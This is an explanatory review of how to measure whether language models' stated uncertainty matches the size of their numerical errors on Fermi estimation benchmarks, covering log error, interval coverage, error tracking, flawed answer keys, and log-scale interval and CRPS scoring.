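# Do language models know the size of their quantitative errors?

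## What it means for a model to know the size of its error

Large language models often answer questions with a number, such as a market size, a distance or a count of cells. Users can ask a model how uncertain it is, and researchers can also estimate its uncertainty from its behaviour or internals. Most research on these signs of uncertainty concerns whether an answer is right or wrong, but a wrong number can be nearly right or off by a factor of a thousand.

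Suppose a model estimates that Mount Everest is 9,700 metres high and that a human body has 30 billion cells, with 70% confidence in each answer. Everest is 8,849 metres high, so the first estimate is about 10% too high. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, so the second is too low by a factor of about a thousand. A grader who marks answers only as right or wrong would mark both wrong, so neither the grades nor the confidences show that the second error is much larger.

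Better calibration would not reveal how large a model's errors are. Even if exactly 70% of the answers that the model gives at 70% confidence are right, the other 30% could all be near misses or all be absurd. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates the standard, narrower notion of uncertainty, which covers only whether an answer is wrong. Its prompt defines uncertainty as "the probability that your answer would be wrong", and a second prompt has a judge answer yes or no to whether each answer matches the reference.

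A looser standard, such as the probability that the answer is within a factor of ten, would distinguish the mountain from the cells, but it would treat an answer 11 times too large the same as one 1,000 times too large. Asking for the probability at many tolerances (within 10%, within a factor of two, within a factor of ten, and so on) would produce a range of plausible values with probabilities attached, so it is simpler to ask for a range directly.

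### Errors and intervals on a logarithmic scale

Much of the evidence comes from Fermi problems, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi: questions whose numerical answer one can only estimate roughly, usually by multiplying a few guessed factors. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a benchmark of them, FermiEval, from the questions of a US school science competition. One item is the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Divide the state's area, about 119,000 square kilometres, by the area of a penny, about 2.9 square centimetres, and the result is around 4 × 10¹⁴. (The benchmark's own answer is 10¹³, some forty times fewer. Even the "true values" in this field can be off by more than an order of magnitude, that is, by more than a factor of ten.)

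For answers that range this widely, researchers measure the log error, the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value:

log error = log₁₀(estimate / true value)

The Everest answer has a log error of +0.04 and the cell count has one of −3. Percentages are a poor substitute because they treat overestimates and underestimates differently. An answer ten times too high is 900% too large and an answer ten times too low is only 90% too small, but both are off by one order of magnitude, with log errors of +1 and −1. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, count an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if its log error is between −0.5 and +0.5, or within a factor of about three either way. They call an answer catastrophic if its log error is beyond ±2, a factor of 100.

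An interval has a lower and an upper bound, and a stated probability, called the nominal level, that the true value lies between them. If a model gives 10 billion to 100 billion cells as its 90% interval, the interval misses the true value. One miss proves little, since one in ten such intervals should miss. A more useful measure is coverage, the share of questions on which the interval contains the true value. If a model gives 100 intervals at a nominal level of 90% and 60 of them contain the true value, its coverage is 60%.

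Intervals that are too narrow for their stated confidence level are a sign of overprecision. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, take the term from cognitive science, where it means unwarranted certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Psychologists distinguish it from overestimating one's abilities and from believing that one is better than other people.

Log width is the base-10 logarithm of the upper bound divided by the lower bound. The interval from 10 billion to 100 billion cells has a log width of 1, and the interval from 9,000 to 10,500 metres has a log width of about 0.07. The two can be compared because log width has no units. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) also removes the units, but by dividing the interval's width by the best estimate. This works well enough for the percentages and salaries the paper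 mostly studies, but when an interval spans orders of magnitude, the result barely depends on the lower bound. With a best estimate of 30 billion, the interval from 10 billion to 100 billion has a relative width of 3.0. Reducing the lower bound to 1 billion raises the relative width only to 3.3, but doubles the log width from 1 to 2.

### Four tests

The question "Does the model know how wrong it might be?" contains at least four questions, and a model can pass the test for one and fail the test for another.

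A model's interval should widen when a higher nominal level is requested, for example 99% instead of 90% for the same question. If the model's beliefs about the logarithm of the answer follow a bell curve, the log width should grow by a factor of 1.57 between those two levels, so an interval of two orders of magnitude becomes one of about 3.1. Checking this doesn't require the true answers, so passing is weak evidence that the model knows the size of its errors. A model could respond sensibly to the requested percentage even if its uncertainty had nothing to do with its errors.

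To test whether coverage is right on average, the researcher pools all the questions and compares the share of true answers that fall inside the model's intervals with the nominal level. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench* that a model that always gives the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage. A model could even match a nominal 90% exactly by giving nine infinite intervals for every one that is certain to miss. Scoring rules that penalize width as well as misses are designed to prevent this.

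Error tracking is the degree to which a model's intervals are wider on questions where its error is larger. The usual measure is the rank correlation between interval width and absolute error, which is 1 when both put the questions in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation has to be computed across questions within one model. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that people who gave narrower intervals captured the true value less often, but that questions with narrower intervals on average had their true values captured more often. Pooling several models could mix these two opposing patterns and produce a correlation that doesn't describe any of the models.

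A model might rank its questions perfectly by how large its errors will be and still make every interval five times too narrow. To check whether the widths are right in absolute terms, one can group the questions on which the model gave roughly the same width and see whether its errors are as large as that width implies. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to define calibration for neural networks that predict a number along with a standard deviation σ (the usual measure of spread). Among predictions with the same σ, the average squared error should equal σ². *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) calls this consistency and distinguishes it from adaptivity, which requires the uncertainty to be right for each kind of input too. A model whose intervals are too narrow in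 biology and too wide in geography can be consistent overall without being adaptive.

These questions are easy to confuse. Bahaj and colleagues tested two OpenAI models since superseded, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and found no correlation between the requested confidence level and the length of the interval. They first raise the possibility that the models lack the concept of confidence, but their appendix shows that the same models gave relatively longer intervals on the datasets where they did worse. Interval length therefore reflected something about difficulty, even though it was not correlated with the requested level.

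### Ten questions and two invented models

A made-up example shows how much coverage and error tracking can differ. Two models answer the same ten questions with the same best estimates, so their errors are identical. Each gives a 90% interval centered on the estimate on the logarithmic scale, so the interval contains the true value whenever the absolute log error is at most half the log width. One model, the flat model, gives every interval a log width of 4. The other, the selective model, gives narrow intervals except on the two questions where both models have large errors.

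| Question | Log error | Flat model: log width | Contains true value? | Selective model: log width | Contains true value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | 4 | yes | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | −0.04 | 4 | yes | 0.4 | yes |
| 3 | +0.06 | 4 | yes | 0.4 | yes |
| 4 | −0.08 | 4 | yes | 0.4 | yes |
| 5 | +0.10 | 4 | yes | 0.4 | yes |
| 6 | +0.12 | 4 | yes | 0.4 | yes |
| 7 | −0.15 | 4 | yes | 0.4 | yes |
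| 8 | +0.25 | 4 | yes | 0.4 | no |
| 9 | −1.50 | 4 | yes | 4 | yes |
| 10 | +3.00 | 4 | no | 7 | yes |

Both models' 90% intervals contain the true value on nine questions out of ten, so coverage exactly matches the nominal level and doesn't distinguish the models. Their intervals differ greatly in how useful they are, though. Around an estimate of 9,700 metres for Everest, the flat model's interval would run from 97 metres to 970 kilometres, and the selective model's from about 6,100 to 15,400 metres. The sizes of their misses also differ. The flat model's interval stops an order of magnitude short of the true value on question 10, while the selective model's one miss is by about 12%.

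Testing more questions or more nominal levels doesn't solve the problem either. Levi and colleagues construct a case in which coverage is exactly right at every level even though the widths are random and unrelated to the errors. The true values follow a standard bell curve around zero. The forecast is always a Cauchy distribution centred on zero (a curve with a similar hump and much heavier tails), and its scale is the absolute value of an independent draw from the same bell curve. The true value divided by that scale follows the standard Cauchy distribution, a known property of such ratios. The true value therefore falls below the forecast's 10% point 10% of the time, below its 50% point half the time, and so on for any percentage.

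Error tracking distinguishes the selective model from the flat one. The selective model's widths have a rank correlation of 0.70 with its absolute log errors, which falls short of 1 because eight of the widths are tied. For the flat model, the correlation is undefined because all ten widths are tied.

The flat model does fairly well on absolute width. Its root-mean-square log error is 1.07, and a normal distribution with that spread has a 90% interval 3.5 orders of magnitude wide. The flat model's interval is 4 orders of magnitude wide. Levi and colleagues point out that a single uncertainty matching the average error of the whole set satisfies their definition but is useless for any particular question, so they also report how much the stated uncertainties vary.

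Dividing all the selective model's widths by four reduces its coverage from 90% to 20%, because only the true answers to questions 1 and 2 still fall inside their intervals. The rank correlation stays at 0.70, since dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the widths. The model is now badly overprecise, but multiplying its widths by four would restore the coverage. Its widths still contain the information that matters most for spotting a thousandfold error, which no multiplier could give the flat model.

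Human estimators look rather like the shrunken model. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions. The intervals contained the true value 43% of the time and would have had to be about 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Still, interval width and error correlated at 0.76 on average. Part of that correlation may come from scale alone, because questions about large quantities tend to produce both larger errors and wider intervals.

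Dividing width and error by the true value, as Qin and Andriushchenko do, removes that effect but introduces another. On question 1, the flat model's interval is about 100 times as wide as the true value. On question 10, where its estimate is a thousand times too high, the interval is about 100,000 times as wide as the true value. The model therefore appears to widen its intervals where it overestimates, even though it never varies its uncertainty and its log width is 4 on both questions.

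### Where to look for a model's uncertainty

The tests apply to any signal that yields a width or at least an ordering of the questions, and researchers have used five.

Researchers get stated intervals by asking the model for a lower and an upper bound. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model choose a full probability distribution, and examines calibration and error tracking separately.

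Stated confidence is the percentage chance a model gives that its answer is right, so it can indicate the size of an error only indirectly, if confidence is lower where errors are larger.

Within-item spread is how much a model's answers differ from one another when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It cannot measure the error that Fortuna and Bertalanič find is common to all those answers.

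Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to candidates for the next piece of text. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) compares them only with whether answers are right or wrong. Epstein and colleagues instead have the model answer with just a power of ten, then convert the probabilities of the possible exponents into an interval.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, train small auxiliary networks to predict how widely a model's answers would scatter. The networks make this prediction from the model's activations, which are the numerical states inside it as it processes a question. The scatter of the answers is a different quantity from their distance to the truth.

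## How large the errors are on Fermi estimation benchmarks

A model's uncertainty can track the size of its errors only if those errors vary in size. They vary widely on Fermi problems, where the same model can come within a factor of three on one question and miss by a factor of 100 million on another. The measurements come from three question sets, and some of their answer keys are more reliable than others.

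### Three sets of questions

*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced realFP, a set of 928 questions from quizzes, science Olympiads and websites, including a Reddit estimation forum. Of these, 558 are reserved for testing. Each question has an answer, some supporting facts and a short program that computes the answer from the facts. For the litres of water a school uses in a week, the facts are 7 days, 516 students and 18 litres per student per day, and the program multiplies them to get 65,016 litres. The questions and answers came from the original sources. Expert annotators added the facts and programs using the internet and their own experience, and the paper warns that these additions are not always accurate. A model's answer of 20,000 litres may result from assuming a smaller school.

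The Science Olympiad set began as a revision tool, *Fermi Questions Practice Website* (landy8697, 2023). Its creator, a graduating high-school student, gathered public tests from the competition's Fermi event into an online bank, which grew from about 1,200 questions to 2,500 within two months. Epstein and colleagues took 1,000 questions from the bank for FermiEval, half for training and half for testing. The answer key records each answer only as a power of ten, so 3 means 1,000 and −1 means 0.1.

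The smallest set is the only one whose answers come from physical measurement. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) ask 15 questions about how many marbles, M&Ms or US quarters fill each of five containers, such as a measuring cup or an Altoids tin. They measured every quantity by hand three times and took the median. The answers range from 13 (marbles in a shot glass) to 382 (M&Ms in a Starbucks cup).

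Even on everyday questions like these, a model can be off by a factor of a thousand. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, answered the question about marbles in a measuring cup 30 times. Its answers ranged from 0 to 73,384, and the true count is 62. The highest answer, nearly 1,200 times too high, used a volume of 3,844 cubic inches for the cup. A US cup holds about 14.4 cubic inches, so that mistake alone accounts for a factor of about 270.

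People did fairly well on the same questions. Chuang and colleagues recruited 230 university students and, for each question, kept the answers of the roughly 65 who knew both the object and the container. The students' median answer was off by 57% on average. The median of 30 answers from the January 2024 version of GPT-4 was off by 100%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B by 49%. Both models are now several generations old.

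### Scores from 2021 to 2026

Science Olympiad judges deduct points for each power of ten by which a team misses. Kalyan and colleagues turned this into a continuous score:

score = max(0, 1 − |log error| / 3)

An exact answer scores 1, an answer ten times too high or too low scores 0.67, and an answer off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0. For the question of how many people are airborne over Europe at any one moment, the correct answer in the key is 85,090. An answer of 100,000 has a log error of 0.07, so it scores 1 − 0.07/3 = 0.98. T5, an early language model from Google, gave that answer by multiplying 10,000 people in the air by ten stations in Europe, and it got the same score that a well-reasoned 100,000 would have, because only the final number is scored.

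After training on realFP questions, T5 scored 0.21 when it answered directly and at most 0.04 when it had to write a program that computed the answer. Answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22. Among systems that received only the question, the best in the 2021 paper scored 0.32. It was a small network that read an encoding of the question and output a number. Kalyan and colleagues had trained it on thousands of template-generated questions as well as the real ones.

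Because the score cannot fall below zero, a billionfold error counts the same as a thousandfold one. Three times (1 − average score) therefore gives the mean absolute log error with every error above three orders of magnitude counted as three. This mean is 2.4 orders of magnitude for T5, 2.3 for the constant guess and 2.0 for the small network. The paper's figure of about two orders of magnitude for its models' average error is therefore a lower bound.

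Later models did better, though slowly at first. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, tested three models with prompts of varying detail. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 0.40 and 0.42, Llama 3 70B between 0.44 and 0.47, and GPT-4 Turbo between 0.47 and 0.50. All three are now old. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 sort the questions into clear, concise ones and the rest, and every model scored higher on the clear ones. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.57 on the clear questions and 0.50 on the others. (Those two figures average to about 0.53, and the paper's overall score for the same prompt is 0.50, so one of the three must be slightly wrong.)

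Sentinel's *REALFP* (May 2026) is a results page for a more recent model, which it describes only as a frontier LLM. Sentinel gave the model 557 test questions without examples and asked it to show its reasoning. The mean score was 0.606 and the median 0.737. Because the median is well above zero, it converts directly into an error of 3 × (1 − 0.737) = 0.79 orders of magnitude, so half the answers were within a factor of about six of the key. A minority of very bad answers pulls the mean score down, so it corresponds to a larger capped error of 1.18 orders, or a factor of 15.

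One might expect the errors to grow with the number of factors in a problem, since each guessed factor adds its own error. Sentinel's results show almost no sign of this. The model scored 0.608 on questions whose reference solution takes at most two steps, 0.599 on those with three or four, and 0.602 on those with five or more. The size of the true answer mattered much more:

| Answer in the key | Questions | Mean score |
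|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 53 | 0.391 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 156 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 146 | 0.659 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 97 | 0.618 |
| Above 1 billion | 105 | 0.530 |

### The distribution of errors in 15 open-weight models

An average score doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Fortuna and Bertalanič provide the most detailed picture of this, from 2.51 million answers by 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They used the 529 realFP test questions that have a positive, finite answer, and each model answered each question about 350 times.

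Depending on the model, between 12% and 34% of answers were correct to the order of magnitude, and between 30% and 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. The median error over all models was 1.86 orders of magnitude, a factor of 72. Five of the 15 models show the range:

| Model | Median error | Within half an order of magnitude | Off by more than 100 times | Off by more than 100 million times |
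|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 times | 34.3% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 times | 28.0% | 33.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36 times | 22.9% | 41.8% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 520 times | 13.6% | 59.8% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 760 times | 11.9% | 62.8% | 13.2% |

The share of answers in the last column is hardly lower for better models. For 13 of the 15 models, including the best and some of the worst, between 8.7% and 11.1% of answers are off by more than a factor of 100 million. This may be partly because some questions have extreme answers. The answers in realFP range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and 43 of the 529 questions (8%) have an answer above 10¹⁵ or below 10⁻¹⁵. On those questions, a model can miss by dozens of orders of magnitude.

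This heavy tail makes the ordinary average almost useless. The mean absolute log error over all answers is 3.65, twice the median, and the largest single error is 142 orders of magnitude. That one answer adds as much to the average as 142 answers each off by a factor of ten. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore count every error above five orders of magnitude as five. The capped mean runs from 1.69 orders for gpt-oss-20b to 2.87 for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The cap removes the difference between an answer off by a factor of 100,000 and one off by a factor of 10¹⁴², but for most practical purposes both are equally worthless.

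The same models did somewhat better on the Science Olympiad questions. Between 15% and 46% of answers were within half an order of magnitude of the answer key, and between 17% and 54% were off by more than a factor of 100. The models differed far more on the 15 container questions, where Qwen2.5 72B got 67% of its answers within half an order of magnitude and Marin 8B got 3%.

These percentages come from 15 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, 11 of which have fewer than 15 billion. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the models' thinking modes, limited each response to 1,024 tokens (very roughly 750 words) and tested no closed or frontier models. A revised prompt, which told the model to break the quantity into factors and track the units, reduced the capped error by 0.20 orders of magnitude in the six models tested with both prompts.

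Two other features of the prompts probably inflate the errors. Both versions ask for explicit reasoning but put the final number before it, so a model that follows the format answers before it has written out any calculation. The prompts also ask for a number without a unit and rely on the question to specify one. If the question doesn't, a model that answers in tonnes when the answer key is in kilograms is off by three orders of magnitude, even if its estimate is correct.

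Despite all these handicaps, gpt-oss-20b had a median error of a factor of nine, compared with a factor of about six for the frontier model in Sentinel's run. The gap is smaller than one would expect between a 20-billion-parameter model that answers first and a frontier model that reasons first. Frontier models may be only modestly better at this kind of estimation, or much of the remaining disagreement with the answer key may come from vague questions and errors in the key, which no model can overcome.

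### Compression toward a million

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so their estimates cluster toward the middle of the range. Each of the 15 models, on average, overestimates values below 10⁶ and underestimates values above 10⁹.

To measure this, they fitted a straight line to each model's median log error on each question against the logarithm of the true value, leaving out the 43 extreme questions. A model that was always right would have a slope of 0, and one that gave the same answer to every question, like the constant guess of 1,000 from 2021, would have a slope of −1, because its guess would be another order of magnitude too low each time the true value rose by one. The 15 models have slopes between −0.21 and −0.48. The true value at which a model's line crosses zero, where its guesses are on average neither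 too high nor too low, has a median of 10^6.3, or about 2 million, across the models.

Qwen3 14B is typical, with a slope of −0.358 and a crossing point of 10^6.2. For a true value of 10^12, the line predicts a log error of −0.358 × (12 − 6.2) = −2.1, an estimate about 120 times too low. For a true value of 1, it predicts +2.2, an estimate about 170 times too high. The crossing point varies more across models than the slope does. It lies between 10^5.5 and 10^9.3 for 14 of the models but is 10^16 for Mistral 7B, which has the highest median log error of the 15 and fits a straight line worst.

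The straight line accounts for a median of only 17% of the variation in a model's average error from question to question. Most of the variation depends on the particular question, and a model can easily greatly overestimate a quantity of 10¹².

Compression needn't be a sign of bad judgment, either. Someone who knows little about a quantity does well to guess closer to typical values, and Fortuna and Bertalanič note that human judgments of magnitude also regress toward the middle of the range. Stretching the models' estimates away from a million wouldn't correct them. To look for a correction, Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line that predicts the true value from the model's average estimate. The slope was below 1, which means that the best correction pulls extreme estimates further toward the middle. This is compatible with compression because, although the estimates are usually too low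 on questions with very large answers, many of the very large estimates are far too high. A user sees only the estimate, so a figure of 10¹² from one of these models is no reason to suspect that the true value is higher.

Errors in the answer key can also look like compression. If the key is too high, a model can seem to underestimate a large answer even when it is exactly right. This effect is probably modest on realFP. The middle half of its answers spans 5.8 orders of magnitude, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4.3 orders. Random errors in the key would need a standard deviation of about two orders to produce even the shallowest of the 15 slopes on their own. Still, the two models with the smallest capped errors on the Science Olympiad questions show almost no compression there. The slope for gpt-oss-20b is −0.06 on those questions and −0.25 on realFP, and for Qwen3.6 27B it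 is 0.00 and −0.22. For the stronger models, some of the compression on realFP may therefore come from the question set.

### Faults in the answer keys

FermiEval's answer keys can be badly wrong. The key for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania is 10¹³. A penny is 19.05 millimetres in diameter, according to the U.S. Mint's *Penny FAQs*, and the state's land area is 44,742 square miles, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Dividing the state's area by a penny's gives 4.1 × 10¹⁴ pennies, or 3.2 × 10¹⁴ if they lie in a square grid with gaps between them, so the exponent is 14 either way. The key's ten trillion pennies would cover about 2.5% of the state. A model that correctly calculates 4.1 × 10¹⁴ has a log error of +1.6 and a score of 0.46.

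Even a correct answer key can differ from the exact answer if it records only a power of ten. NC Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* (2020), the North Carolina rules for the event, requires teams to round up to the next power of ten if the leading number is 5 or more, and down otherwise. *SciOly Fermi Practice*, the site that hosts the question bank, uses the same rule, so 2,000 becomes an exponent of 3 and 5,000 becomes 4. A key of 10⁶ can stand for anything from 500,000 to just under 5 million.

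Another of FermiEval's printed questions asks how many feet of label are needed to wrap enough soup cans to fill an Olympic pool. With the can size stated in the question and a pool of 2,500 cubic metres, the answer is about 2.1 million feet. The answer key is 10⁶, which is correct under the rounding rule, but a model that answers 2.1 million has a log error of +0.33.

Under this rule, a perfect estimate has a log error between −0.3 and +0.7. If the leading numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is +0.2, and about one perfect estimate in five falls outside the ±0.5 band that Fortuna and Bertalanič count as correct. They warn about the offset, but they assume that the key drops the leading number, which would put the error of a perfect estimate between 0 and 1, with an average of +0.5, a larger distortion than the competition's own rule implies. Either way, the Science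 Olympiad set is too coarse to detect whether a model is biased by a factor of about 1.5, though it can still be used to detect whether the model is off by a factor of 100.

The answer keys in realFP are full numbers, but some rest on doubtful reasoning. For the number of cigarettes smoked throughout history, the program multiplies 6.9 trillion cigarettes a year by 157 years, which assumes that people smoked as many in the 1860s as they do today. Sentinel reports finding keys that are plainly wrong, including one for a physics question that used the wrong formula, and advises readers not to assume that a low score means the model failed. Liu and colleagues dropped two test questions because of inaccurate answers.

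Fortuna and Bertalanič searched for such cases systematically. They flagged a question if the models largely agreed with each other (the middle half of their estimates spanned no more than one order of magnitude) but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. They found 29 such questions out of 529, or 5.5%. Four of the 29 have a value that can be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduces the median error over all models from a factor of 72 to a factor of 61, so such faults account for only a small part of the errors.

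The true share of wrong answer keys could be higher or lower than 5.5%. The search misses a wrong key when the models disagree with one another, as they often do on hard questions. It also flags correct keys when the models share a mistake, and the 15 models often err in the same direction on the same question. Sentinel (2026) is using the slower method of writing new questions, with notes on the source of each factor in the answer, and had written 29 by May 2026.

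The container questions are a useful control because their answer keys come from actual measurement, so bad keys cannot explain large errors on them. All 14 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested on these questions overestimated on average. The bias ranged from negligible for the best model to 3.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2,000, for the worst.

Wrong answer keys inflate a model's apparent miss rate more when the nominal level of its intervals is higher. If 5.5% of the keys are so wrong that no sensible interval would include them, a model whose 90% intervals contain the real answer exactly 90% of the time will have a measured coverage of about 85%. A model with perfect 99% intervals will have a measured coverage of about 94%, so it will appear to miss six times as often as it really does. Key errors at this rate cannot explain the overprecision that Epstein and colleagues report,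 with nominal 99% intervals that contain the key only 65% of the time. For perfect 99% intervals to score that low, about a third of the keys would have to be wrong.

Faulty answer keys also distort measures of error tracking. A model can answer some of the affected questions well, and it should give narrow intervals on those. If its interval for the pennies runs from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁴, the grader records high certainty together with a fortyfold error. A few such questions lower the rank correlation between interval width and error, so a model whose widths track its true errors quite well will appear to track them poorly.

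## How a numerical interval is scored on a logarithmic scale

When intervals are scored by coverage, a miss by 1% counts the same as a miss by a factor of a million. Errors on Fermi problems vary that much, so a score should penalize the distance of a miss as well as the interval's width, as the interval score does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace this score to papers by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. Many authors call it the Winkler score.

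### The interval score term by term

For an interval from l to u with a nominal level of 1 − α, and a true value y:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer bound, if y is outside the interval)

The first part is the interval's width. The second is zero if the interval contains the true value and otherwise grows in proportion to the miss. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Lower scores are better. (Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher is better, but most later work has the opposite convention, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).)

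Everest is 8,849 metres high. A 90% interval of 8,000 to 9,000 metres contains the true height, so its score is its width, 1,000. An interval of 9,000 to 9,500 metres is half as wide but misses by 151 metres, so it scores 500 + 20 × 151 = 3,520.

If the model had called that second interval a 99% interval, the multiplier would be 200 and the score 30,700, so scores at different nominal levels are not comparable. This partly explains why GPT-4o-mini's average score in the study by Epstein and colleagues rises from 28 at the 90% level to 238 at the 99% level.

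The score is the same whether the true value lies in the middle of the interval or right at its edge. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, counts this as a drawback for teaching people to estimate.

### Why honest bounds score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

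The multiplier makes the interval score proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the lower bound of a 90% interval by a small amount d. The width falls by d, but the penalty grows by 20d if the true value is below the bound. If the forecaster believes that this has probability p, the expected penalty grows by 20pd. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score when p is below 5%, and lowering it improves the expected score when p is above 5%. The best lower bound is the one the forecaster thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, and by the same reasoning the best upper bound has a 5% chance of being too low.

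The expected score is therefore best for the 90% interval that leaves 5% on each side. A model could honestly give a 90% interval with 2% below it and 8% above, but its expected score would be slightly worse. Qin and Andriushchenko prompt models for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, without mentioning equal tails.

Language models are usually tested without being shown the scoring rule, so they have no reason to tailor their intervals to it. Propriety still matters, because under an improper rule the best-scoring model may be one with intervals that misstate its uncertainty. It matters even more if developers train models on the score, as Qin and Andriushchenko suggest.

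### Taking logarithms of the bounds and the truth

On the raw scale, questions with large answers swamp all the others. A 10% miss on a quantity of a trillion costs more than a thousandfold miss on a quantity of a million. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore replace the two bounds and the true value with their logarithms and average over all questions, which gives the mean log interval score. For one question:

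log interval score = log(u / l) + (2/α) × (log(l / y) if y is below the interval, or log(y / u) if y is above it)

In base 10, the first part of the score is the log width, and the second depends on how many orders of magnitude the interval misses by. Epstein and colleagues get the same score by applying the ordinary interval score to base-10 exponents. Greenberg gives an equivalent rule and points out that the units no longer matter, so converting both the question and the answer from inches to miles leaves the score unchanged.

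Suppose the true value is 10⁷, or 10 million, and a model gives one of the following 90% intervals.

| Interval | Score on the log scale (base 10) | Score on the raw scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 1 + 20 × 1 = 21 | 181 million |
| 10⁸ to 10⁹ | 1 + 20 × 1 = 21 | 2,700 million |
| 10⁴ to 10⁸ | 4 | 100 million |

The first two intervals are each one order of magnitude wide and miss by one order of magnitude, so they tie on the log scale. On the raw scale, the high miss has a score about 15 times as large (larger scores are worse). Raw scoring also penalizes low misses very lightly, because a positive estimate can't be more than 10 million below the true value. An absurd interval of 1 to 10 would score 200 million, only 11% more than the interval of 10⁵ to 10⁶. On the log scale it would score 121.

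Taking logarithms keeps the score proper because it preserves order. If a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the quantity is below 10⁵, they also think there is a 5% chance that its logarithm is below 5. The forecaster's honest bounds on the log scale are therefore the logarithms of their honest bounds on the raw scale. Gneiting and Raftery prove more generally that a score of this kind remains proper under any transformation that never reverses the order of two values.

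Computing raw scores and then taking their logarithms is not a valid substitute for scoring on a logarithmic scale. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can favour overconfident forecasts. The logarithm shrinks the largest penalties most. Suppose a narrow interval scores 0.1 on four questions and 38.1 on a fifth, while a wide one scores 4 on all five. Lower scores are better, so the wide interval has the better average, 4 against 7.7. If we take the base-10 logarithm of each score before averaging, the narrow interval has the better average, −0.48 against 0.60.

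The other shortcut is to divide each raw score by the true value. This also removes the units, but Bosse and colleagues warn that it can make the score improper, and on Fermi problems the distortion can be huge. Division penalizes misses more heavily when the true value is small than when it is large, so a forecaster can improve its expected score by aiming low. If its beliefs about the base-10 logarithm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it does best by dividing both honest bounds by about 200.

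The raw and log scores are both proper, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Bosse and colleagues rescored COVID-19 forecasts by seven models for 32 European locations. The models' ranking on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their relative average scores changed considerably because the log scale gave more weight to small countries and quiet periods.

### Scoring a full distribution

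An interval gives no information about which values inside it the model considers most likely, or how far outside it the true value might be. If a model gives a full probability distribution, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the predicted probability that the quantity is at most x. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for thresholds below the true value and 1 from the true value upwards. The score adds up the squared difference between the two over all possible thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery also give an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

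CRPS = (average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the true value) − ½ × (average distance between two random draws from the forecast)

The second part of the score gives a forecast partial credit for being spread out. If the forecast puts all its probability on one value, this part is zero and the score is the absolute error. The logarithmic version measures all distances between logarithms, so the score of a single number is its absolute log error.

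The logarithmic score is a separate rule, despite its similar name. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the true value, so it gives no credit for probability placed near the truth. CRPS does give credit for it, which matters for numbers that a model writes digit by digit. As *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) points out, 0999 and 1000 are adjacent values under CRPS although they differ in every digit.

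Sentinel scores its new Fermi questions with a version of the logarithmic CRPS. One question is what fraction of the Grand Canyon the world's annual concrete production would fill. A model estimated about 0.05%, but the answer key has a value close to 0.3%. The model assumed that the world produces a few billion tonnes of concrete a year, which is roughly the figure for cement, and cement is only about a seventh of concrete by weight.

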